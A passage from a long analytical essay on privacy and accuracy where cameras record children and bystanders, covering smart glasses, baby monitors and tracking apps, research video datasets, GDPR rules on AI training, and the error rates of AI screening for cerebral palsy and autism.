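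People also have good reasons to photograph strangers. Street photography, journalism and most holiday pictures would be impossible if everyone in the frame had to agree. Filming can also protect people from officials. The EDPB cites the *Buivids* case, about a Latvian man who filmed police officers in a station and posted the video on YouTube. If he had needed everyone's consent, the officers could have stopped him. The Court of Justice held that data protection law applied, but that the video might qualify for the protection given to journalism.

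Opponents of a ban add that the law already punishes misuse. Harassment and voyeurism are crimes in many countries whatever camera the offender uses, and anyone can film secretly with a phone. Engadget's *German nonprofit files criminal complaint over Meta smart glasses privacy* quotes Meta's claim that its glasses have safeguards "that go beyond what any smartphone offers". In *Meta smart glasses ban ignores Europe's wider surveillance threat*, Markeviciute (2026) questions whether a ban would be proportionate. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) favours education and better product design.

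These arguments make a stronger case against a ban than for leaving things as they are. People have learned to notice when someone points a phone at them, so a phone gives some warning. A writer at Aestumanda (2026) who defends the glasses for disabled users accepts that they differ from phones in this way, and that a small white light can't protect privacy on its own. Laws against misuse also depend on the victim finding out, which a hidden camera prevents. In the UK, the law may not help even a victim who does find out, as Oonagh discovered.

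Better design could protect bystanders without taking the glasses from blind people. Reading a medicine label takes one picture, which the device can delete as soon as it has read the words aloud. Bitkom's guide distinguishes such processing from storing a recording, and regulators could use that distinction to set much stricter rules for storage. They could require a conspicuous light and a sound for any video the glasses keep, and require the camera to shut down if someone disables either. Determined offenders would still find ways around these rules, but most wearers would not try.

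Banning camera glasses at particular venues is easier to defend than banning their sale, especially in changing rooms and toilets. Venue bans should allow for people who need the glasses. The hackers' conference DEF CON reportedly made no exceptions in 2026 and reminded people with prescription pairs to bring other eyewear. Other eyewear doesn't help someone who uses the camera to read signs. The drawback of an exception is that it may require a blind visitor to explain his eyesight to a doorman.

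Suppose a blind father at a playground asks his glasses where his daughter is, and the camera also captures eight other children, whose parents he has not asked. If the glasses tell him that she is on the slide and then delete the picture, the other children lose almost nothing and he can look after his daughter. If the provider keeps the picture, the other children's parents have a fair complaint, mainly against the provider. He may also save a clip of his daughter and send it to her grandmother, as other parents do with their phones. Before posting the clip publicly, he should cut or blur the other children, or ask their parents.

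## Using the recordings again for training and research

A provider that keeps a picture of a playground, or a night of video from a cot, can later use it to train software or pass it to researchers. Someone who accepted the original recording has not necessarily accepted these later uses. A mother who wants an alert if her son's face is covered is trying to protect him tonight. Training a better detector on the same video may protect other babies in two years and earn the company money, but her son will probably have outgrown the camera by then.

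Reuse is also harder to reverse than watching. A parent can switch off a live picture, and a company can delete a stored clip. But in training, every recording in the set slightly adjusts the same very large number of values inside a model, so nobody can simply remove one baby's contribution afterwards.

Parents have a reason to agree, because the detector that protects this woman's son was probably trained on recordings of other people's babies and would be worse if all their parents had refused. Patients have a similar reason to take part in medical research, but researchers still have to ask them, and the American rules on research with children also limit the risk that parents may accept. The GDPR is more flexible in that a company that did not rely on consent to collect data may use it for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Improving the same alarm is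 much closer to what the mother signed up for than developing a language test for toddlers.

### What four monitor companies allow themselves

CuboAi is the most explicit about training. Under its *Privacy Policy*, it uses recordings to teach its algorithm to recognise dangers such as a covered mouth or nose, and promises to use them for nothing else except the monitoring itself. It relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training, so it doesn't ask parents for separate consent. It does ask for consent before analysing sleep or breathing rate, because it accepts that these are health data. Training might need the same consent, since teaching software to notice when a baby may be unable to breathe is arguably also an attempt to learn about health.

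The camera deletes its own video after 18 hours, and CuboAi deletes clips of alerts after 30 days. Photos that the camera takes at regular intervals stay on the company's servers until a parent asks for their deletion or, normally, until nobody has logged in for three years. The policy sets no separate period for copies used in training. According to CuboAi's *International Standard Guidelines for Customer Data Protection*, a parent who withdraws consent in the app loses the account, all its data and the service. European law also lets her object to the training alone, and CuboAi acknowledges that right, but if she uses the app's button to withdraw consent, she also loses the alarm.

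Owlet's *Privacy Policy* (2026) is broader and lets the company use customers' data to train AI models, explore new features and work with research partners, as far as the law permits. Its examples of the data Owlet collects include heart rate, oxygen levels, sleep patterns and photos that parents upload, but not video from the camera Owlet also sells, so parents can't tell whether the company trains on that video. In the terms for Europe and the UK, Owlet promises to get consent for AI development where the law requires it, so parents have to work out when that is.

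Philips collects much less. Its sleep software runs inside the camera unit, and Philips doesn't store the video the software analyses. If parents separately agree to help improve the feature, the unit sends technical measurements every minute, such as the software's confidence level and the baby's detected position in the picture. After 15 days, Philips strips the identifiers from these measurements and keeps a copy for product development. If parents turn on the optional labelling of cries, the unit sends the sound of the cries to Zoundream, which is responsible for its own use of them, so parents have to read a second company's terms to find out about reuse.

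In *Our privacy policy*, a short summary for customers, Nanit promises never to sell information and to store none after a customer closes an account. The summary doesn't mention training. Nanit's older *Privacy Policy* (2022) listed video of the crib among the information the company collected, and research and new products among the uses of that information, but it doesn't establish what Nanit does now. Customers have had more reason to ask since Nanit announced the plans that Schneier relays, because software that tracks speech and motor skills usually has to learn from recordings of many children.

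Nanit is more careful when it works with a university. Its *Privacy Notice for Research Participants* covers a study with Oxford Brookes University on parents' thoughts, bedtime practices and children's sleep. Parents must give explicit consent. Nanit links their questionnaires to summaries of their child's sleep, removes names and email addresses, and sends the result to the university, which keeps it for ten years. Families can withdraw their data until the analysis starts. A baby's sleep data deserve as much care when a company uses them to develop a product as they do in a university study.

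### Apps that log babies without filming them

Parents type feeds, naps and nappy changes into baby-tracking apps, which turn them into charts or predictions. The apps don't film anyone, but they are relevant because researchers have examined what happens to this information more closely than they have for most baby cameras.

Pybus, Matheson and Lachmansingh (2026), in *Extraction-by-design*, audited 14 Android apps from the European and British app stores. Most had at least a million downloads, though the researchers accepted newer AI apps with 10,000. They mainly studied each app's manifest, a file that declares the app's components and the permissions it needs. They used two language models to help read the files and checked the answers against the original text. They then compared the files with what each company told parents, and used the apps themselves to see what information parents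 could enter.

All 14 apps shared data with third parties. Ten (elsewhere the article says all 14) automatically switched on advertising identifiers, which let advertisers connect a parent's activity across apps. One app contained ten packages of outside software and another only one, so developers evidently have some choice. In eight apps, the file didn't match what the company had told parents. Some companies stated in the app store that they shared no personal data, but disclosed in their privacy policies that they shared it with advertisers.

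Two of the apps, BabyCentre and What to Expect, belong to the same group and openly reserve the right to sell health information to advertisers. They may share a mother's due date. What to Expect's file contained components labelled "miscarriage" and "stillbirth". Three apps with AI features used parents' entries to develop their own models and offered few ways to opt out.

The researchers examined how developers had set up each app but did not measure any data leaving a phone. A component labelled "miscarriage" may never send that word to anyone. They also left out iPhones, where Apple makes it easier to refuse tracking. The audit is good evidence that companies build these apps to share data and describe the sharing badly, but it can't show what any advertiser knows about a particular baby.

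Pybus and colleagues also found a gap in Google's rules. Google restricts advertising identifiers in apps for children, but a baby-tracking app counts as an app for parents. The baby loses the protection because the parent is the user, as may also happen under COPPA.

### Cameras on infants' heads

Researchers who study how children learn have collected video from cameras that infants wear on their heads. The best-known collection, SAYCam, follows three children from about six months to two and a half years old, for roughly two hours a week. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) puts the total at 478 hours. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026).

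*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) describes a model trained on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child. The model learned to match what the child was seeing with transcripts of what people were saying to him. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that a learner can pick up some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language. It doesn't prove that infants learn this way, since infants don't get transcripts. How infants learn words is still a serious scientific question, and video of a child lying in a cot would hardly help to answer it.

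Parents gave permission for the SAYCam recordings, and were unusually well placed to do so because each family included a psychologist. The researchers had approval from ethics committees, screened the videos, and obtained spoken agreement from everyone whose face appears, with written consent where possible. People who pass someone wearing smart glasses have no similar protections. Other scientists must apply for the recordings with approval from their own ethics board, as *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes. Access is open to nonprofit institutions.

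Agreeing to appear in a video is different from agreeing to everything researchers later do with it. Most of the speech in SAYCam comes from the adults looking after the children. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) used software to transcribe 325 hours of BabyView recordings from 19 families, and a second program to pick out the adults' speech. The transcription software made about 35 errors per 100 words. A grandmother who agreed to be in a video of a baby learning to talk may not have expected software to transcribe what she said, possibly with errors.

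The children have the least control over how their recordings are reused. As an adult, one of them could ask the archive to stop sharing his recordings, but many laboratories already have copies. Researchers had trained models on the SAYCam videos by 2020. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that others have since used 194 hours of recordings from the same child as Vong and colleagues. The collection includes only three children, so it is also hard to keep them anonymous. The paper that introduced SAYCam mentions a diagnosis that one of them later received. His family presumably agreed to this, but he may eventually wish they hadn't.

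The collections are still acceptable because they help answer important questions and the researchers asked permission from people who understood the request. Archives could improve on that permission by contacting each child at 18, as clinical trials do when a participant comes of age, and asking whether to keep sharing the recordings.

### Photographs that nobody offered

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, a public list of links to almost six billion captioned images from the internet. Developers had used the list to train popular image generators. A month later the organisation reported another 190, of Australian children. Its researcher had looked at less than 0.0001% of the collection, or fewer than 6,000 images, so the full number is almost certainly far larger.

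Some entries identified the children. One photograph showed two boys, aged three and four, with a caption that gave their full names and their preschool in Perth. Other pictures came from family blogs or from videos that parents had shared with a small audience. Nobody had asked the children or their parents about training, and no ethics board had reviewed the use. Anyone could download the list, whereas scientists must apply to see SAYCam.

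LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, agreed to remove its links to the photographs Human Rights Watch had found. In August 2024 it released a new version without them, which also omitted more than 2,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Removing the links didn't take the pictures offline, and the new version didn't change copies of the old list or models that developers had already trained on it.

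In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, partly because of the risk to children. It lifted the order in August after Meta agreed to give users more information and to exclude data from the accounts of under-18s. The exclusion protects teenagers who post pictures of themselves, but it doesn't cover pictures of babies posted on their mothers' accounts, where such pictures usually are.

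### Blurring, deleting and starting again

Developers can reduce these problems before training begins. Blurring faces hides most bystanders, and a model that detects falls doesn't need to identify who fell. But blurring leaves voices, name labels and the inside of the house in the recording, and it ruins video for studying how babies respond to faces. Processing the video inside the camera is more reliable because the company never receives it. The company then can't learn from the system's mistakes unless some families send it examples, so it should ask for volunteers and perhaps pay them.

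Deleting a recording prevents new uses and leaks of that copy, but it doesn't change a model that has already been trained on the recording. A model can also retain more of its training data than people might expect. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to recover 350,000 images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers had used LAION's lists, and got close copies of about 100. They had chosen images that appeared many times in the training data, so a family photo that appears once is much less likely to resurface. For most children, a company's use of their picture without permission is a stronger ground for complaint than the risk that a model will reproduce it.

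Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Two American settlements from the same day in May 2023 differed on this point. In the Alexa case, Amazon had to delete certain recordings of children and could not use them to train algorithms in future. Ring, a camera company Amazon owns, had let staff watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without permission. It had to delete the videos its staff had unlawfully reviewed and the models and algorithms derived from them.

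In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission reached a similar settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the customers' images and the algorithms built from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. A 2025 settlement with Apitor, a maker of toy robots, concerned outside software that had collected children's locations through its app. Apitor must now make sure such software follows the children's privacy rule. A duty like this would help with many of the problems in the baby-tracking audit.

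European regulators have comparable powers. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted that these regulators may order a company to erase a model if personal data was used unlawfully to develop it and milder measures would not be enough.

Ordering a company to delete a model takes away what the company gained by breaking the rules, which a fine may not do. But a regulator has to discover and prove the violation, and the company has to know which recordings it used to train which models. If the company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Deletion may also remove something useful, such as an alarm that other families rely on.

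Retraining without the child's data is often a better answer for a small, specialised model. A monitor company is likely to retrain its detector from time to time anyway, and it could promise to leave out every child whose parents have objected since the last version. Retraining a large general-purpose model because of one family would be extremely expensive. Researchers have proposed ways to remove the influence of particular data from a model without full retraining, but verifying that they have worked is difficult. Companies that build large models therefore have more reason to exclude children's recordings from the start.

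### Europe's argument over training and objections

Whether companies can reuse recordings to train AI depends largely on whether they need consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent. They would still have to weigh those interests against the observed person's, with particular regard to children. Anyone could object to the use of their data without giving a reason. The GDPR currently gives people such an unconditional right only against direct marketing.

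The Council, which represents EU governments, agreed its position in October 2026. It kept legitimate interests as a basis for training but, as Soares reports, replaced the unconditional right to object with the conditional one in Article 21, under which people have to object on grounds relating to their particular situation. People would not lose an existing right, because the unconditional one was only a Commission proposal. Neither text is law yet, although Pybus and colleagues write as if the GDPR had already changed in 2025.

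Supporters of both texts can point out that legitimate interests are not a new legal basis for training. The EDPB accepted in the same 2024 opinion that companies may sometimes rely on them. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, which inevitably include pictures of children. On this view, the proposals mostly give companies more certainty. They also spare a developer from contacting millions of people whose names it may not know.

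Critics are more worried about what happens when someone objects. Sardeli, the noyb lawyer, told Soares that the Council's text would let companies "continue training without obstacles". That slightly overstates it, since a company would still need compelling grounds. But the company itself first decides whether its grounds are compelling, and most people won't take the matter to a regulator. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, added that it is currently very hard to prove that a company trained on someone's data at all.

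The difference between the two texts matters a great deal for babies. Suppose a mother objects to training on her daughter's recordings because the girl is too young to agree. That reason applies to every baby, so a company could reply that it has nothing to do with her daughter's particular situation. Under the Commission's version, the mother could object without giving a reason. A monitor company could easily leave the recordings out, because it stores them by account.

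Neither version would do much to protect the children at the playground. Their parents have no account with the company that makes the glasses and don't know that it has the picture, so they can't object. A company that wants to train on pictures like this should have to remove the bystanders first, or use other pictures.

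## What can be inferred from video and sound, and how often it is wrong

Companies train software on recordings of children so that it can infer more from later recordings. Some of these inferences are things parents could see for themselves, such as a blanket over a baby's face. Others, such as a raised risk of autism, are guesses at the result of an assessment the baby has not had.

| Kind of inference | Example | What could show that it is wrong |
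|---|---|---|
| Event | A fall, a covered face | Someone looks at the room or the video |
| Present state | Pain, hunger, distress | The person says how she feels, if she can |
| Diagnosis | Autism in a three-year-old | A full clinical assessment |
| Prediction | Cerebral palsy in a three-month-old | Waiting months or years |
| Identity | The name of a man in a café | Someone who knows him |

A person's present state can be harder to check than a prediction. A nurse can see whether a man is on the floor, and doctors can later confirm whether a baby has cerebral palsy. But if software reports that a baby is hungry, there may never be an independent way to check, because she can't talk yet and won't remember it once she can.

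A name inferred from a face is easy to check, but the software has many chances to get it wrong. Suppose smart glasses compare every face they see with 500 stored contacts and wrongly match one pair in 100,000. After the wearer passes 200 strangers, the glasses will have made 100,000 comparisons and, on average, given one stranger a contact's name.

### From a moving baby to a neurological state

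Gleason, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate prediction of neurologic changes in critically ill infants using pose AI*, used 4,705 hours of video (about 282,300 minutes) of 115 infants at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The infants were also having EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. The researchers wanted to know whether video alone could show that a baby was sedated or that her brain was not working normally. Their method, pose tracking, works as follows:

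1. People mark up to 14 body points, such as shoulders and feet, on 2,351 still frames.
2. Software learns from these frames to find the same points in new video. In infants it had not seen before, it was typically within five pixels, when half the height of a baby's head was about 26.
3. For each minute, the software calculates how much each point moved around. It divides this by the distance from nose to neck, so that a baby close to the camera doesn't seem more active than one further away.
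4. A second program learns which patterns of movement went with sedation or with an abnormal EEG.
5. Given a new minute of video, it estimates the probability of each.

The first three steps measure movement, and the last two infer something from it. The researchers report accuracy as an AUC, the chance that the program scores a random minute with the condition above a random minute without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect program would score 1. For abnormal brain function, the AUC was 0.90 on new minutes from infants the program had already learned from, but 0.76 on new infants. The lower figure is the better guide for a hospital, since its next patient will be new to the program. The program detected sedation more accurately, with an AUC of 0.87 on new infants.

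Infants were often too well wrapped to measure. Only 47% of the video showed enough of the body, and after further exclusions the researchers built their prediction programs on 118,823 minutes from 63 infants.

Babies move less when they are sedated, but also when they are asleep, cold or ill. Doctors cooled one newborn to protect his brain, and the program's estimate of the probability that he was sedated rose when the cooling began and again after he received a sedating drug. The program was probably responding to his stillness, so its estimate is useful to a doctor who knows about the cooling but could mislead someone who doesn't.

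### Movement, breathing and falls

Detecting movement alone is much easier. Addison, Gunturi and colleagues (2025), in *Touchless monitoring of neonatal activity*, filmed 61 newborns in two American hospitals with a depth camera, which measures distance instead of colour. Their software classified each baby as moving or still, second by second. Its **sensitivity**, the share of real cases a system detects, was 93.8%. Its **specificity**, the share of non-cases a system correctly rules out, was 92.2%.

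When the researchers trained the software in Los Angeles and tested it in Utah, specificity fell to 81.5%, meaning the software mistook nearly one still second in five for movement. Training in Utah and testing in Los Angeles caused no such drop. One researcher on the team, which included staff of the device maker Medtronic, decided what counted as movement by watching the video. This is a fairly minor weakness, because anyone can watch the same clip and see whether an arm moved.

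Breathing is harder to measure. In *Camera-based respiratory rate monitoring in unmodified neonatal intensive care* (2026), Grafton, Thomson and colleagues recorded 20 preterm babies for about 24 hours each. While nobody was handling the baby, the camera gave a usable reading 57.8% of the time. When the standard monitor also gave a usable reading, the two differed by an average of 1.44 breaths a minute. They often failed at different times, so at least one gave a usable reading 75.3% of the time.

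When a baby took fewer than 25 breaths a minute, the average error rose to 7.57 breaths a minute and the camera gave a usable reading only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had only three hours of such data, and the standard monitor is also unreliable at low rates. But parents and nurses most need an alarm when a baby is breathing very slowly. The results support using a camera to follow trends over a day. The researchers did not test whether it could detect a baby who stops breathing.

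The camera often doesn't get a clear view of the baby. *Neonatal pose estimation in the unaltered clinical environment* (Grafton, Warnecke and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of 24 babies at the same Cambridge hospital. Something covered the chest about half the time, and babies lay on their sides 44% of the time. Both made it harder for software to locate the torso. Software trained on pictures of adults had an accuracy score of 0.22 out of 1 on newborns, compared with 0.70 on adults.

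Falls are visible on camera but rare. There were only 17 in the Korean cancer ward's 3,002 admissions with AI cameras. If such a system raised one false alarm for every ten admissions, nurses would answer about 300 false alarms and at most 17 real ones. With so few real falls to learn from, developers often train software on healthy young volunteers who fall on purpose, which looks quite different from an 85-year-old sliding slowly down the side of her bed. But a nurse can check a fall alarm in seconds, so its errors are easier to tolerate than those of a diagnosis.

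### Cries, pain and the adults who label them

Software can detect a cry fairly easily, but working out what the cry means is much harder. The labels used to train or test software for this usually come from a parent or carer, who may judge by when the baby last ate or by what stopped the crying. But a baby who settles after a bottle may have wanted to be held, and most crying stops eventually whatever anyone does.

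Software can also have a high accuracy without being able to tell cries apart. If 80 of 100 test cries are labelled "hungry", software that labels every cry "hungry" is 80% accurate. A company that sells cry-labelling software should publish its results for each label and compare them with the guesses of a parent who has not heard the cry but knows when the baby last ate and slept.

Other studies of current states have the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Video Assessment of Neonatal State* compared newborns' head and hand movements in 49 smartphone recordings with nurses' ratings of how aroused they were, so it can show at best that the video measurements match the nurses' ratings. Researchers at Mount Sinai counted babies as sedated if they had received certain drugs, regardless of how drowsy they were. A specialist judged brain function from the EEG once per calendar day,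 so a baby who recovered by evening kept the same label until midnight. Gleason and colleagues note that specialists often disagree about EEGs.

Adults with advanced dementia may be unable to report pain, so carers look for grimaces, groans and guarded movements and score them on a checklist. An app called PainChek automates part of this by using a phone camera to analyse the person's face. Researchers usually test such tools by comparing their scores with those of trained observers. If the observers miss pain in people whose faces barely move, for example because of Parkinson's disease, software that also misses it will still look accurate. Many people with milder dementia can say whether something hurts, so carers should ask them before relying on a camera.

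*Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* cites a study in which two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, came close to human performance at recognising emotions in faces. Such tests usually count an answer as correct if it matches the emotion that an actor was portraying or that other viewers saw, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can identify how a particular resident feels.

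If software wrongly tells a healthy adult that she is stressed, she can object, and the developer can learn from the complaint. An infant can't complain, and if a resident with dementia says she is fine, staff may believe the software instead. The developer is therefore less likely to hear about errors involving these people and may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the system works.

### Predicting cerebral palsy

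Researchers can check predictions by waiting for the outcome. At three to four months, most babies make small, continual "fidgety" movements, and their absence is a strong warning sign of cerebral palsy. Trained clinicians look for these movements in a one- to two-minute video.

Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026), in *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*, tried to automate clinicians' judgement of whether an infant shows fidgety movements, using videos of 1,053 infants from a high-risk clinic in Philadelphia. Their software tracked each baby's pose and predicted the clinicians' judgement from 38 features, such as speed and left-right symmetry. The researchers set aside 186 infants before building anything and ran the finished model on them only once, so they could not keep adjusting it until it did well on the test. The AUC was a moderate 0.77, and only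 about 19 of the 186 babies lacked fidgety movements. Because the software was predicting the clinicians' judgement, this result does not measure how well it predicts cerebral palsy itself.

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (2022) checked predictions against later diagnoses in 557 infants at high risk of brain injury around birth. Sensitivity was 71% and specificity 94%. The **positive predictive value**, the share of positive results that are correct, was 68%. This is useful information for families who already know their baby is at risk.

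There is a good argument for testing other babies too. Passmore, Kwong and colleagues (2024), in *Automated identification of abnormal infant movements from smart phone videos*, note that only half of infants with cerebral palsy have obvious risk factors at birth, and that trained assessors are scarce. Their software analysed 503 videos that caregivers had recorded at home. The software's sensitivity was 76% when measured against assessors' scores, according to *Automatic Infant Movement Assessment Using Pose-LBP Features*.

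But about 2.1 babies in 1,000 have cerebral palsy, compared with roughly 150 in 1,000 of the high-risk infants in the 2022 study, judging by its figures. If that study's software were equally accurate on 100,000 ordinary babies, it would flag about 149 of the 210 with cerebral palsy and nearly 6,000 without it, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

Small studies can't establish how accurate such systems are. *A machine learning study highlighting the challenges of fidgety movement recognition* included 95 infants, but doctors judged only six to be at high risk. Missing one of those six lowers the measured sensitivity by 17 percentage points.

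### A thousand toddlers

Autism screening shows most clearly how most of a fairly accurate test's positive results can be wrong. In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (2023), Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues tested a tablet app called SenseToKnow on 475 toddlers at four American clinics. The app plays short films while the tablet's camera records the child's gaze, expressions, blinking and head movements, and whether the child turns when called by name. Of the toddlers, 49 were autistic, 98 had another developmental or language delay, and 328 had neither.

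In telling autistic toddlers from those with neither, the app identified 87.8% of the autistic children (its sensitivity), and 40.6% of the children it flagged were autistic (its positive predictive value). Its specificity was 80.8%. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, confused the first two figures and reported that the app had identified 40.6% of the autistic children.

Suppose that 1,000 toddlers take a test with 88% sensitivity and 81% specificity, and that 30 of them are autistic, which is close to the American rate of one in 31.

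- Of the 30 autistic toddlers, the test flags about 26 and misses four.
- Of the other 970, it wrongly flags 19%, or about 184.
- It therefore flags about 210 toddlers, of whom 26 are autistic.

About one flag in eight is right. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition, was 13% among the toddlers in the comparison that produced the 40.6% figure. Perochon and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 2%, 8.8% of the toddlers the app flagged would be autistic. About one in five younger siblings of autistic children are autistic, and in that group the test in the example would be right in about 54% of the cases it flagged.

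A negative result is much more informative. Only about four of the 790 toddlers the test doesn't flag are autistic, or roughly one in 200.

Giving the flagged children a second test greatly reduces false alarms, but it also misses some autistic children whom the first test caught. The table shows two possible second tests. One is the M-CHAT, a parent questionnaire that had a sensitivity of 39% and a specificity of 95% in a study of more than 25,000 children in ordinary clinics, cited by Perochon and colleagues. The other is a hypothetical test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

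| Tests that a child must fail | Autistic toddlers flagged, out of 30 | Others flagged, out of 970 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 26 | 184 | 13% |
| First test and questionnaire | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| First test and imaginary test | 24 | 18 | 56% |

The questionnaire removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses 16 of the 26 autistic toddlers the first test found. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If shyness causes some children without autism to fail both, the questionnaire removes fewer false alarms than the table shows.

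Perochon and colleagues found that combining the app with the questionnaire raised both sensitivity and specificity to about 92%. These figures are probably too high, because the questionnaire also helped to decide which children got a full assessment and which ones the researchers counted as neurotypical. When they used only the app's most confident answers, which covered two-thirds of the children, the positive predictive value at 2% prevalence rose from 8.8% to 21.9%. An app can therefore be more useful if it gives no answer when its confidence is low.

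The team has since tested the app in families' homes. *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers* (Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 93.3% among 620 toddlers, and 84.3% of the toddlers the app flagged were autistic. But 30% of the toddlers in the study were autistic. If 30 in 1,000 were, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 28% of flags correct, which is still more than twice as high as one in eight.

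Duke University's *Closing the Gap in Autism Screening and Care Through Interdisciplinary Innovation* describes a further study of 350 children, in which every child gets an expert assessment. The team hopes the US Food and Drug Administration will clear the app and expects doctors to prescribe it. The study was still recruiting in March 2026, according to CenterWatch's *SenseToKnow Autism Screening Device Validation Study*. According to NIMH's *Digital Autism Screening Tool Could Enhance Early Identification*, the researchers are also exploring whether the app works on infants aged six to nine months, and they do not intend it to be the only basis for a diagnosis.

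### Asking a general-purpose model

Parents can show a home video to a general-purpose model without a prescription. *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on short videos of 99 children. The unmodified model identified 16 of the 49 autistic children and wrongly flagged six of the other 50. After the researchers trained it further on 400 videos that clinicians had scored, it identified 31 and wrongly flagged ten.

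The further training nearly doubled the number of autistic children the model found. It would do little to help parents interpret a positive result, because if 30 in 1,000 toddlers were autistic, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from about 8% to 9%. The researchers got better results by having the model score 30 behaviours and using a simpler statistical program to classify each child from those scores. That program was right about 77% of the time.

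In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43 clips of preschool children playing at home, 12 of them autistic. They ran eight versions of their system repeatedly, at the setting meant to make answers as consistent as possible. Between 16% and 37% of clips still got different verdicts on different runs. A parent who runs such a system only once can't tell whether a second run would give the opposite verdict.

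Asking the model several times doesn't solve this. When Li and colleagues simply asked the model for a verdict, it flagged nine of the 31 typically developing children on every run. Repeating a question tests whether the model's answers are consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. A proper second test needs new evidence, such as a clinician's assessment or a conversation with the child's nursery.

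Li and colleagues reduced these errors by no longer having the model judge whether a child is autistic. The model only lists the behaviour visible in the video, with times, including behaviour that counts against autism. It may record that a child failed to respond to her name only if an adult in the clip called it. A second step accounts for the child's age, and a fixed formula adds up the evidence. This system flagged no typically developing child on every run and was 86% accurate overall, though it missed three of the 12 autistic children every time.

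Both studies are small, and they used different clips and instructions, so they don't show which model is better. Newer models may well do better than either. Purpose-built software has sometimes had an advantage. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* describes a specialised program that outperformed the older GPT-4V at classifying how autistic children interact with their parents.

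### Who is missing from the samples

SenseToKnow raised false alarms much more often for Black toddlers than for White toddlers. Among toddlers who had neither autism nor a delay, the app wrongly flagged 13 of 28 Black children (46%) and 44 of 255 White children (17%). Twenty-eight children are too few for a precise estimate, but chance alone would not easily explain so large a gap. Perochon and colleagues report the difference and call for larger samples. Duke University's account of the app quotes the psychologist Geraldine Dawson, who helped to lead the project, as saying that its accuracy did not differ across racial and ethnic groups, which is broadly true of sensitivity but not of false alarms.

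A small or unrepresentative sample can hide a problem or suggest one that isn't there. In the Cambridge breathing study, 16 of the 20 babies were White, and the camera was more accurate for the other four. It was less accurate for babies under a kilogram, who may need monitoring most.

Studies also leave out children who are harder to classify. The 99 children in Honarmand and colleagues' test were either autistic or neurotypical, and none had only a language delay. Yet parents who worry about autism often have a child who is slow to talk, and the software must be able to tell which of these children are autistic. SenseToKnow's sensitivity fell from 87.8% to 81.6% when it was used to distinguish autistic toddlers from all others, including those with delays.

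### What people miss

Human observers make many of these mistakes too. In the large study of the M-CHAT, the questionnaire missed 61% of autistic children, and only 14.6% of its positive results were right. An app that finds 26 of 30 autistic toddlers compares well with that, even though only one in eight of its positive results is right. Clinicians who watched the same short home videos that Gemini was given were about 70% accurate, roughly the same as the model after its extra training.

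Grafton (2025) explains in *How can we … use machine learning and computer vision* that nurses in neonatal intensive care look after several babies at once, often in covered incubators, and can miss a brief seizure. The University of Cambridge's *A second set of eyes for nurses* reports that software beat average human performance at locating uncovered babies, but did worse on babies who were fully covered or lying on their sides. The human benchmark came from people without clinical training who marked pictures of adults, so the result does not show that the software outperforms nurses.

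Missed cases can harm children by delaying treatment. American children are typically over four when they are diagnosed with autism, although signs can appear by 18 months, and Honarmand and colleagues argue that support before the age of three brings the largest gains. Segado and colleagues similarly argue for starting rehabilitation for cerebral palsy before the age of two.

False alarms worry parents and can also lengthen the wait for specialists. If all 210 flagged toddlers in the example are referred to a specialist, seven out of eight appointments go to children who aren't autistic, and the 26 who are may wait longer. Some of the other children will have a different developmental delay that is worth finding. The trade-off is better for cerebral palsy, because a trained assessor can check a flagged video in a few minutes. Even if only one flag in 40 is right, watching 40 short videos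 to find one affected baby may be a good use of the assessor's time, as long as nobody tells the other 39 families that their child is probably disabled.

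## What a model should say about a person it observes

An assessor who checks a flagged video for signs of cerebral palsy works for a clinic, which has the baby's records and rules about who hears the result. A general-purpose model usually has only the clip and the user's question. The person in the clip can't correct the user or the model, and the user may be that person's mother, landlord or someone who found the clip online. It is hard to decide how much weight the answer should give to the interests of the person in the clip, as distinct from the user's.

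### What developers tell their models

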